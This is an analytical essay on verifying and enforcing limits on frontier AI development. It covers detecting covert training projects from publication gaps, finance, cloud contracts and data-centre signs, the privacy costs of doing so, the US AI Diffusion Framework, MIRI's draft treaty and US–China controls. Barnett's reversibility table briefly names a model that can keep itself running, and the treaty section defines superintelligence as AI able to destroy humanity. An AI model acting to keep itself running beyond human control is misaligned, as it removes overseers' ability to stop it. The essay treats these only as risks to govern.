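Georgy Flyorov's discovery of the American bomb project is the best-known case of someone detecting secret research from an absence of publications. In 1940 Flyorov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak found that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own, and announced it in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign physics journals in a university library in Voronezh. He found no response to the discovery and no other new work on fission, even from the scientists who had led the field. He concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin that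 April.

He was right, more than three years before the first American test. It is less certain how much the letter mattered, because Soviet spies had obtained British reports on a uranium bomb the previous autumn.

Flyorov's inference worked because fission research had been unusually open and busy. Physicists published nearly a hundred papers on fission in the year after its discovery, so a sudden stop needed an explanation. He also knew the field well enough to notice which physicists had stopped publishing. But American physicists stopped publishing in 1940, before there was a full bomb programme, so a reader who reached the same conclusion that winter would have been wrong on much the same evidence.

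AI companies already withhold much of their research for commercial reasons, so a lack of papers from their staff is weak evidence of frontier development. It is stronger evidence when academics stop publishing, or when a company that usually publishes its methods, such as DeepSeek, stops. The number of people who stop also matters. If a researcher averages one paper a year and the timing is random, the chance of a year without one is e⁻¹, or 37 percent. For ten such researchers working independently, the chance that none of them publishes is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. However, if all ten have joined the same secretive company, its publication policy explains the silence, and the company may be selling an ordinary product.

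The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, systematically collects and analyses scientific literature. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests doing the same for AI. He expects this to work mainly against people who break the rules openly, for instance because they object to the rules on principle.

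### Money, data and cloud contracts

American companies that raise private money often have to file a short notice with the securities regulator within 15 days of the first sale. The notice gives the amount but little detail on how the company will spend it. A developer with a wealthy parent company, as DeepSeek had, may have no funding round to detect.

Banks see much more of a company's spending than the public does. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that financial institutions report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, and that governments compare these reports with customs records. If a region imported far more chips than its declared data centres needed, officials would have a reason to investigate. Bank reports have exposed hidden activity before. In the early 2010s, one helped uncover an international bribery scheme,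 and the authorities seized more than $100 million. But American banks now file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, so a report of an unusual chip purchase could be missed.

Trade and procurement records can identify particular buyers. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth $13.4 million in total, a tiny part of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, thousands of procurement documents that the Chinese army published show it buying American chips and AI models distilled from American models. These records are good evidence of the purchases they cover, but they don't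 show how many others there were.

Data contracts reveal more about purpose. A labelling company that has to find virologists to grade a model's answers knows which skill its customer wants to improve, usually before the model's release. Some suppliers also disclose their contracts to investors. When Reddit prepared to list its shares in early 2024, it disclosed data licences worth $203 million. But developers can take most of their training text from the open web, so the absence of a data contract is very weak evidence that no one is training a model.

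Large cloud contracts can become public long before anyone uses the chips. In June 2025, Oracle disclosed a cloud contract that it expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year, starting about two years later. Oracle didn't name the customer, but reporters soon identified it as OpenAI. Only the cloud company would see a smaller contract, so a government would need reporting rules to learn of it. Cloud contracts are also evidence about compute, so counting a contract separately from the data centre it pays for means counting the same chips twice.

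### Physical signs of data centres

A data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips needs roughly 10 megawatts of power and must shed as much heat. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that the chips would fit in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of big towers beside such a small building is conspicuous. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four smaller ones. This was a small test by one open-source project, and intelligence agencies may do better.

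A site with 10,000 H100s could already repeat GPT-4's training run in about 78 days, on the assumptions Sastry and colleagues used for that model. As algorithms improve, smaller sites will be able to do the same, and a government relying on physical evidence will miss more of the projects it cares about.

Electricity records can help identify data centres, whose power use is high and steady, while most businesses use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines also use power this way, and officials have identified 137 of them in the United States alone. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is few enough for analysts to examine one by one. The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites.

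Construction gives the most warning. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre takes one to three years to build. The fastest exception is xAI's Colossus cluster, completed in 122 days, which leaves a government little time to investigate and respond. Satellites can also watch a country without its consent. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a promise not to interfere with such monitoring, borrowed from Cold War arms treaties.

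Physical evidence shows roughly how many chips there are and where, but not what they are being used for. Hiring and data contracts can suggest what a company is trying to build, but they give only a vague idea of its scale.

### Combining weak evidence

An analyst can combine signals by starting with the odds that a firm has a hidden frontier project and multiplying them by a *likelihood ratio* for each signal. The ratio is how often the signal appears at firms with such a project, divided by how often it appears at other firms. The frequencies below are invented to show the method:

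| Signal | Firms with a hidden project | Other firms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires several people who have managed large runs | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Signs a large cloud contract | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Buys specialised data or labelling | 80% | 40% | 2 |

Suppose officials have a shortlist of 21 firms and believe that exactly one has a hidden project, so the odds for each firm are 1 to 20. If one of them shows all three signals, and the signals are independent, its odds become:

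1/20 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 1.2

Odds of 1.2 to 1 equal a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 55 percent. That is reason to question the firm but far from enough to punish it. An analyst also has to count missing signals. If there is no cloud contract, the ratio of 4 becomes 20%/80%, or a quarter, and the probability falls to about 7 percent.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. An ordinary company that has just raised money will often hire engineers, rent chips and buy data in the same few months. Suppose half of the innocent firms that hire also sign a cloud contract, and 70 percent of that half also buy data. Then 30% × 50% × 70%, or 10.5 percent, of innocent firms show all three signals, instead of the 2.4 percent that independence implies. If 57.6 percent of firms with hidden projects still show all three, the combined ratio falls from 24 to about 5.5, and the probability that the firm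 has a project is only about 22 percent.

A fourth signal that was more specific to hidden projects would help more than another ordinary sign of growth. For example, officials might find that the same firm was using a large data centre whose purpose it could not explain. If this were 20 times as common among firms with hidden projects as among other firms, the probability that the firm had one would rise from 22 to about 85 percent.

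Officials who watch many firms will get many false alarms. Among 2,000 innocent firms, about 48 would show all three signals if the signals were independent, and about 210 if they were linked as above. Requiring all three signals would also miss 42 percent of real projects, because not every project produces every signal. Officials could catch more projects by investigating any firm that shows at least two of the three. If the signals are independent, this would find 93 percent of projects but also flag about 424 of the 2,000 innocent firms.

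The IAEA aims for a similar success rate, about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). However, its inspectors can measure a physical substance in declared facilities, and nobody has measured any of the frequencies that someone trying to detect frontier AI development would need.

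How many false alarms a government can tolerate depends on how easily it can check them and how much harm a mistake would do. A domestic regulator can write to 424 firms and ask what they are training, and firms that lie can face legal penalties. A government monitoring a foreign country has to investigate each lead with its own intelligence agencies, and a mistaken accusation could damage an agreement that the other country was keeping.

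### How long a secret project could stay hidden

Published studies mostly estimate how much a secret project could hide, which is easier than estimating how long it could last. Wasil and colleagues describe ten detection methods and assume an opponent that is trying to hide. They aim to detect cheating before it gives a state a meaningful advantage, combining several imperfect methods to cover each other's gaps. They present the list as a starting point rather than a systematic assessment.

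*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to propose six largely independent layers of checks on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Three layers use devices in or near the chips and still need substantial research. The other three (whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence) could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work. The paper treats financial audits and open-source information only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. This is a lower rating than Wasil and colleagues' list suggests. It seems right for a hostile state, but the same records would be much more useful against a company that keeps ordinary accounts and has commercial suppliers.

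Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a project. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, leaving out many others who would notice something, such as the people who build and maintain data centres. If each person had an independent chance p of revealing a project in a given year, the chance that at least one of N people did so would be:

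1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of talking in a given year, which is a guess, the chance that at least one does is 25 percent a year for 287 people and 71 percent for 1,254. The average time until someone talked would be about three and a half years for the smaller group and under ten months for the larger. If each person's chance were ten times lower, both times would be ten times longer. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and the public learned its purpose only when the United States used the bomb. Soviet intelligence had found sources inside it well before then. A rival's spies may therefore matter more than a public leak, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

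*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. A state that did try could still hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though this would be difficult at the top of that range. In Epoch AI's data on chip owners, which the paper also uses, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips belong to identified companies and another 1.12 million to China as a whole. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Public information about whole clusters is even less complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 and estimates that these are 10 to 20 percent of all that exist.

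The newest estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and concern a scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development. The group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. It also expects, with 80 percent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the agreement and facing competent American monitoring, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous proof. A reader quotes that estimate in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions, and gives the median as 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

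That scenario implies a world total of more than 100 million H100 equivalents, so even a small percentage is a lot of compute. Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, 1.5 million H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in about half a day. The estimate covers only the chips China could collect before the agreement starts, and leaves out the chance that the United States would find the project later. The group's members disagreed about how to model covert projects and say they remain very uncertain.

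The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to frontier development, is more confident. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* calls it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a training run spread across many sites secret, because any of the sites or technicians involved could give it away. That argument is reasonable for today's methods, but it weakens as AI systems do more of the work and fewer people need to know about the run.

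Detecting a project would not reveal how dangerous it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that models a developer uses only internally are harder to assess than public ones, and that spies, leaks, whistleblowers or interviews might be needed to learn what they can do.

Studies cannot determine how much remaining uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a year would be enough to police a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover those tests. War on the Rocks argues that both governments' numbers were political judgements rather than technical findings.

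### The privacy cost

Employment records, bank transfers and travel reveal a great deal about people's private lives, whereas a satellite image of a cooling tower reveals almost nothing, and nearly all the people these records describe are doing nothing wrong. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, though broader definitions reach tens of millions. If a government monitored 30,000 researchers, a method that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each year would put 300 innocent people under suspicion annually. Many would probably be foreign-born, and prosecutions of academics under the China Initiative have already given such researchers a reason to leave the United States.

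Treating researchers as suspicious because they stop publishing would create a further problem. People also stop when they fall ill, have children or lose interest, and they should not have to explain this to an intelligence agency.

Researchers also disagree about how far monitoring should go. The options Scher lists include software that records activity on employees' work devices and research into better lie detectors for screening researchers and officials. He accepts that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Their caution is more persuasive, since a state could use a reliable lie detector on journalists and political opponents long after any AI agreement had ended.

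A government could limit intrusion by starting with public information about companies and examining a company's contracts only if several signals suggested frontier development. Access to an individual's records could require a court's approval, as a search of their home usually does. Getting approval would slow an investigation by weeks, which matters little when a data centre takes a year to build but could matter a great deal if the project were already training a model.

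Whistleblower programmes need much less surveillance, because they collect information only when someone chooses to provide it. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties resulting from their reports, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI programme could copy the rewards and the protection from retaliation, but large payments might attract false reports from people with a grudge, so investigators would need other evidence before acting on a report.

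## Regimes that combine several levers

A developer that cannot buy enough chips can wait for better algorithms, rent chips abroad, or copy a model that someone else has trained. A second lever is worth adding to a chip limit if it closes one of these routes. A lever that only restricts what the chip limit already prevents adds burdens and little benefit. A ban on investing in Alibaba would probably be an example, because the company has plenty of money and too few chips.

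### What a second lever adds to a chip limit

The delay from a compute cut is t = ln k / ln g, where k is the factor by which a government cuts a developer's compute and g is the yearly gain from better algorithms. This formula allows a rough comparison.

| Measures | k | g | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold cut in chips | 10 | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Hundredfold cut in chips | 100 | 6 | 2.6 years |
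| Tenfold cut, with algorithmic progress slowed to threefold a year | 10 | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Hundredfold cut, with the same slowdown | 100 | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Any of these, if the developer gets a model that already has the capability | | | About zero |

Relative to the tenfold cut, tightening the chip limit adds 1.3 years of delay and slowing research adds 0.8. Doing both brings the total delay to 4.2 years, rather than the 3.4 years that adding the gains would give, because slowing research multiplies any delay from the chip limit by about 1.6. Slowing research therefore achieves little when the chip limit is weak. With only a twofold cut in compute, it adds about three months.

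Chip limits rarely stop a developer's compute from growing. If smuggling, rentals and domestic chips let it grow fourfold a year, the tenfold cut delays the developer by about nine months, instead of the 15 months it would if compute stayed constant. Slowing research progress to threefold a year then adds a little over two months to the delay, while stopping the growth in compute adds almost seven. A government in that position would do better to enforce its existing limit than to add a second lever.

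The danger of a stolen model grows with the length of the planned delay. Suppose a model with the capability already exists and has a 25 percent chance of leaking each year, which is a guess. The average delay is then:

(1 − 0.75ᵗ) / −ln 0.75

The risk that someone copies the weights reduces the planned delay from the tenfold cut on its own from 1.3 years to an average of 1.1, and the delay from the strictest combination from 4.2 years to 2.4. Perfect security for the weights would therefore add two or three months to the first delay and about 1.8 years to the second.

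### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. In the preamble, excerpted in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials worried that advanced models would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They also expected large benefits from the same models if approved users worked with them under secure conditions.

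The framework required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended mainly on where the buyer was based. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text:

| Where the buyer is based | Chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence needed after the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules | Allowed, with security conditions for copies stored elsewhere |
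| Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | Licences normally granted up to a national cap for 2025–2027 | Licences normally refused |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused |

The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s, and a government could double it by giving the US government certain assurances. Under the assumptions Sastry and colleagues used for GPT-4, that many H100s could repeat the model's training run in about 16 days.

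The cap was also less strict than it looked. Most buyers could get up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A data-centre operator approved for one country could have installed about 320,000 there by 2027, without using up the national cap, provided that the two governments had an arrangement. The cap's main effect would have been to push large buyers into the approval scheme, where they had to accept conditions on much more than chips:

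- They had to meet a high US government security standard, with an outside audit every year. The details included server rooms without windows and either constant guard patrols or alarms with a 15-minute response.
- They had to account for their chips twice a year. Operators approved for a single country also had to show that they could verify the chips were still there, for example from the time signals took to reach nearby servers.
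- They could not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies.
- They had to follow the American rules on outbound investment, even if they were not American.
- They could not train a model covered by the weight control outside the partner countries, or rent out chips to a company from elsewhere for that purpose.

Several of these conditions made up for weaknesses in other levers. For example, the United States cannot forbid a Saudi fund to invest in a Chinese laboratory, but it could have required the fund not to do so as a condition of selling chips to a Saudi cloud company with the same owners. Without the weight control, a company could have trained a model where chips were plentiful and then sent the weights to a country that could not buy the chips.

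Operators with worldwide approval could put no more than a quarter of their AI compute outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one non-partner country. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) explains the worry behind such limits, which is that data centres tend to go where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and those governments may not share American priorities or may be hard to insulate from Beijing.

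The weight control covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It also exempted any model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model. The exemption was sensible, but it gave foreign developers some influence over an American control, because a Chinese company that published a stronger model would have freed more American models from the licence requirement.

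The framework left other routes open. It let approved operators rent out chips for inference and sell access to models, which is all a company needs for distillation. It also let permanent employees of companies from partner countries see the weights without a licence, whatever their nationality. This spared those companies much paperwork but left them to guard against insiders themselves.

Days before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. It told its officials not to enforce the rules and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The department said the framework burdened companies and damaged relations with the countries it put in a second tier.

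Both complaints had some basis. Poland and Portugal, both NATO and EU members, faced a cap while Sweden and Ireland did not, and the framework put new conditions on most of the world mainly to stop leaks to a few countries. But the security conditions and the control on model weights, which had little to do with the tiers, disappeared along with them. Opponents of one part of a combined regime can bring down the rest, especially when an administration adopts the whole regime as one rule in its last week.

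Events since then support the framework's reasoning more than its design. Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia, and Washington did not close that gap until November 2026. A national cap might have slowed this, but it would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips for inference, which the framework allowed.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a much stricter combination. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and would press other countries to join. A technical body would run it day to day. The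 training rules work by compute:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of models that already exist | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |

The last row is there because by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Governments could not prevent people from running those models, but they might prevent large improvements to them.

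A run that needs approval would go through these steps:

1. The developer reports the training code, the data and the expected FLOP to the technical body.
2. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both have to agree in writing before training starts.
3. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

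The parties would also have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000, into declared and monitored sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, and go on running existing models. The limit of 16 follows from the training rules. At the 50 percent utilisation the draft assumes, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with an unmonitored cluster could do a small run easily but a forbidden one only very slowly.

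That margin lasts only if algorithms don't improve. If they improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take 10²² in 4.2 years, and 16 chips will be able to train it in a week. At sixfold a year, this will happen in 2.6 years. Algorithms can also improve suddenly, and one estimate puts the gain from the Transformer alone at about sevenfold. Scher and his colleagues therefore want to restrict research on more capable general AI and on anything that would undermine monitoring, though they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They would allow narrower work, such as research on self-driving cars.

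The chip rules would in turn help enforce the research rules. If inspectors found an unlisted method in a developer's code, they would have evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Governments would also use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

These parts depend on one another but don't serve as backups. If chip monitoring fails, the research rules can't stop someone from training a larger model with known methods. If the research rules fail, unmonitored clusters soon become dangerous too. If five parts all have to work and each has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so, the whole regime has a 59 percent chance of working. In practice the chances would be linked, because all five parts need the same political commitment. While that commitment lasts, the regime is more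 likely to work than the 59 percent figure suggests, but every part is vulnerable to the same change of government.

The draft also gives rough estimates of how much time a rival's agreement to pause would add. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. By those estimates, China's participation would add about a year and a half, which is more than slowing research adds to a tenfold cut in chips.

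China would have to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, and the United States would have to give up its lead. Scher and his colleagues accept that neither government is willing yet, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted hundreds of inspections under the START I arms treaty. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign, so they cite as a precedent the separate arrangement under which international inspectors already visit its nuclear sites.

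*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a combination that gives governments more reason to consent. Belfield would have an international agency check each country's rules on frontier training, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. The United States and its allies might also run frontier training as a joint project. The scheme would not ban research or large training runs, so it would do less to stop a dangerous model. But it offers access to chips in exchange for cooperation on safety testing and security, as the Diffusion Framework did for investment and security. This works only while buyers cannot get good chips elsewhere.

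Scher and his colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor training runs and track researchers. They reply that racing ahead is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but for anyone who doubts that, the harm from surveillance is certain while the benefit is speculative.

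The plan also assumes that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous, so it lets people keep using all of them. That assumption looks less safe than it did in 2025, because the House committees reported that Zhipu's open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools, though this may not amount to a catastrophic danger.

### Which failures a government could reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI. He rates how reversible each one is:

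| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Chips that governments cannot locate | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| New training methods and inference scaling | Chip production that they cannot track | AI companies' political influence |
| Development of a dangerous model | Training spread over many small sites | States refusing inspection |
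| Release of a dangerous model | Failure of research restrictions | Weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Release of a model that can keep itself running | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

All five developments in the first column involve knowledge or trained models, which governments cannot take back once they spread. Governments could in principle collect scattered chips again, though at great expense. A government that can adopt only a few measures therefore has a reason to make weight security a high priority, even though it causes no visible delay until somebody tries to steal a model.

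Barnett also marks which failures cause or worsen others, and eight of them can lead directly to the development of a dangerous model. One sequence starts with a reversible failure:

1. States refuse inspection, so nobody can tell whether others are obeying the research restrictions, and the restrictions fail.
2. Algorithms and methods for training across many sites keep improving.
3. Somebody trains a dangerous model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.
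4. If that model can do AI research, restrictions on human researchers matter much less.

Diplomacy could repair the first failure but would come too late to help much by the third. A second lever can fail in the same way and for the same reason as the first.

The order in which governments build the parts matters too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the tools treaties need most, such as meters on chips, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that they would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of between 420 and 6,600 over those 5.5 to 8 years. A treaty that waited for the meters without restricting research would therefore get them after its training limit had lost most of its value. MIRI's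 draft relies on human inspectors first, which is faster but more intrusive.

Barnett's ratings are judgements. He accepts that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether a step is premature, so his argument is strongest for steps that would do little harm if taken too soon. He recommends finding out where chips are, selling small customers remote access instead of chips, and keeping chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept inspection.

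The last of these steps may conflict with denying chips to China. If export controls push China to build its own chip industry, inspectors under a future treaty would have more factories to monitor and could enter them only with Beijing's permission.

### The American and Chinese mixtures

Neither government has a planned combination. Each has added measures one at a time, through different agencies and for different reasons:

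| Lever | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences for exports, limits on renting abroad, and some approved sales of H200s | Limits on buying Nvidia chips, partly to help domestic chipmakers |
| Capital | Limits on investing in Chinese AI, with a near-total ban proposed | Cancellation of Meta's purchase of Manus, and reported approval rules for American money |
| People | A $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, and licences for helping advanced Chinese chip plants | Exit bans and reported travel approval for AI staff |
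| Models | Accusations of distillation, and bills still before Congress | A proposal to license exports of the most advanced models and methods |

The American measures mostly limit the compute that Chinese developers can use. Washington does nothing to slow algorithmic progress, and it has had no export control on model weights since it dropped the Diffusion Framework. Chinese developers can therefore still use the main ways around the chip limit, while the proposed investment ban would add another obstacle for Chinese companies that are already short of chips.

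Some American measures also work against others. The Treasury wants to stop nearly all investment in Chinese AI, while the Commerce Department approves chip sales to Chinese companies. The visa fee discourages the hiring of researchers whose departure could weaken Chinese laboratories.

Beijing's measures are aimed more consistently at keeping skills and technology in the country, but travel limits do not restrict what Chinese companies publish. Requiring licences to export the most advanced model weights would close part of that gap, though Chinese developers might lose the foreign users they gained through free models.

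Washington and Beijing sometimes reinforce each other's controls by accident, as when Beijing kept out most of the H200 chips Washington had approved. Beijing's retaliation is hard to distinguish from policies it would have adopted anyway. Beijing has restricted exports of raw materials for chipmaking and threatened countermeasures over the distillation claims, and it need not respond to an American measure in kind. A government that adds a lever therefore risks losing something it values elsewhere in the supply chain. It may also make the other side less willing to accept the inspections an agreement would need.

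### Evidence that combinations work better

The best evidence for combining levers comes from controlling chips and chipmaking equipment together. A ban on chips alone would have left China free to buy the machines and make its own chips. With both controls in place, Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in H100 equivalents. But both controls apply to the same supply chain, so they support restricting compute at several points more than they support adding controls on data, talent or capital. The rule on American staff at Chinese chip plants may also have helped.

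A small experiment by O'Brien and colleagues also found that data filtering and a second safeguard each stopped attacks that the other missed, but the combination remained vulnerable to an attacker who used two methods at once. Governments face much the same problem with a developer that can both smuggle chips and distil models.

Zhipu is the clearest case on the other side. Although it was on the Entity List and therefore faced stricter outbound investment rules, the company raised money elsewhere and released one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. The controls may still have delayed or weakened that model.

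The case for broader combinations still rests on argument rather than experience. The Diffusion Framework never applied to anyone, and MIRI's agreement is a draft. The arithmetic shows how two levers would interact if a government could halve the rate of algorithmic progress, but no government has tried. Supporters often cite nuclear treaties, which combine controls on material and equipment with inspections. Scher and his colleagues say such precedents show only that similar measures are feasible. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature or despite it, and nobody knows how many other countries would have done so without it.

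Washington could learn more by introducing its measures one at a time, but its current timetable puts two close together. The new limits on renting chips abroad take full effect around mid-February 2027, and the Treasury's final investment rule is due by 13 March. If Chinese developers release fewer models that spring, officials will have little way of telling which measure was responsible.
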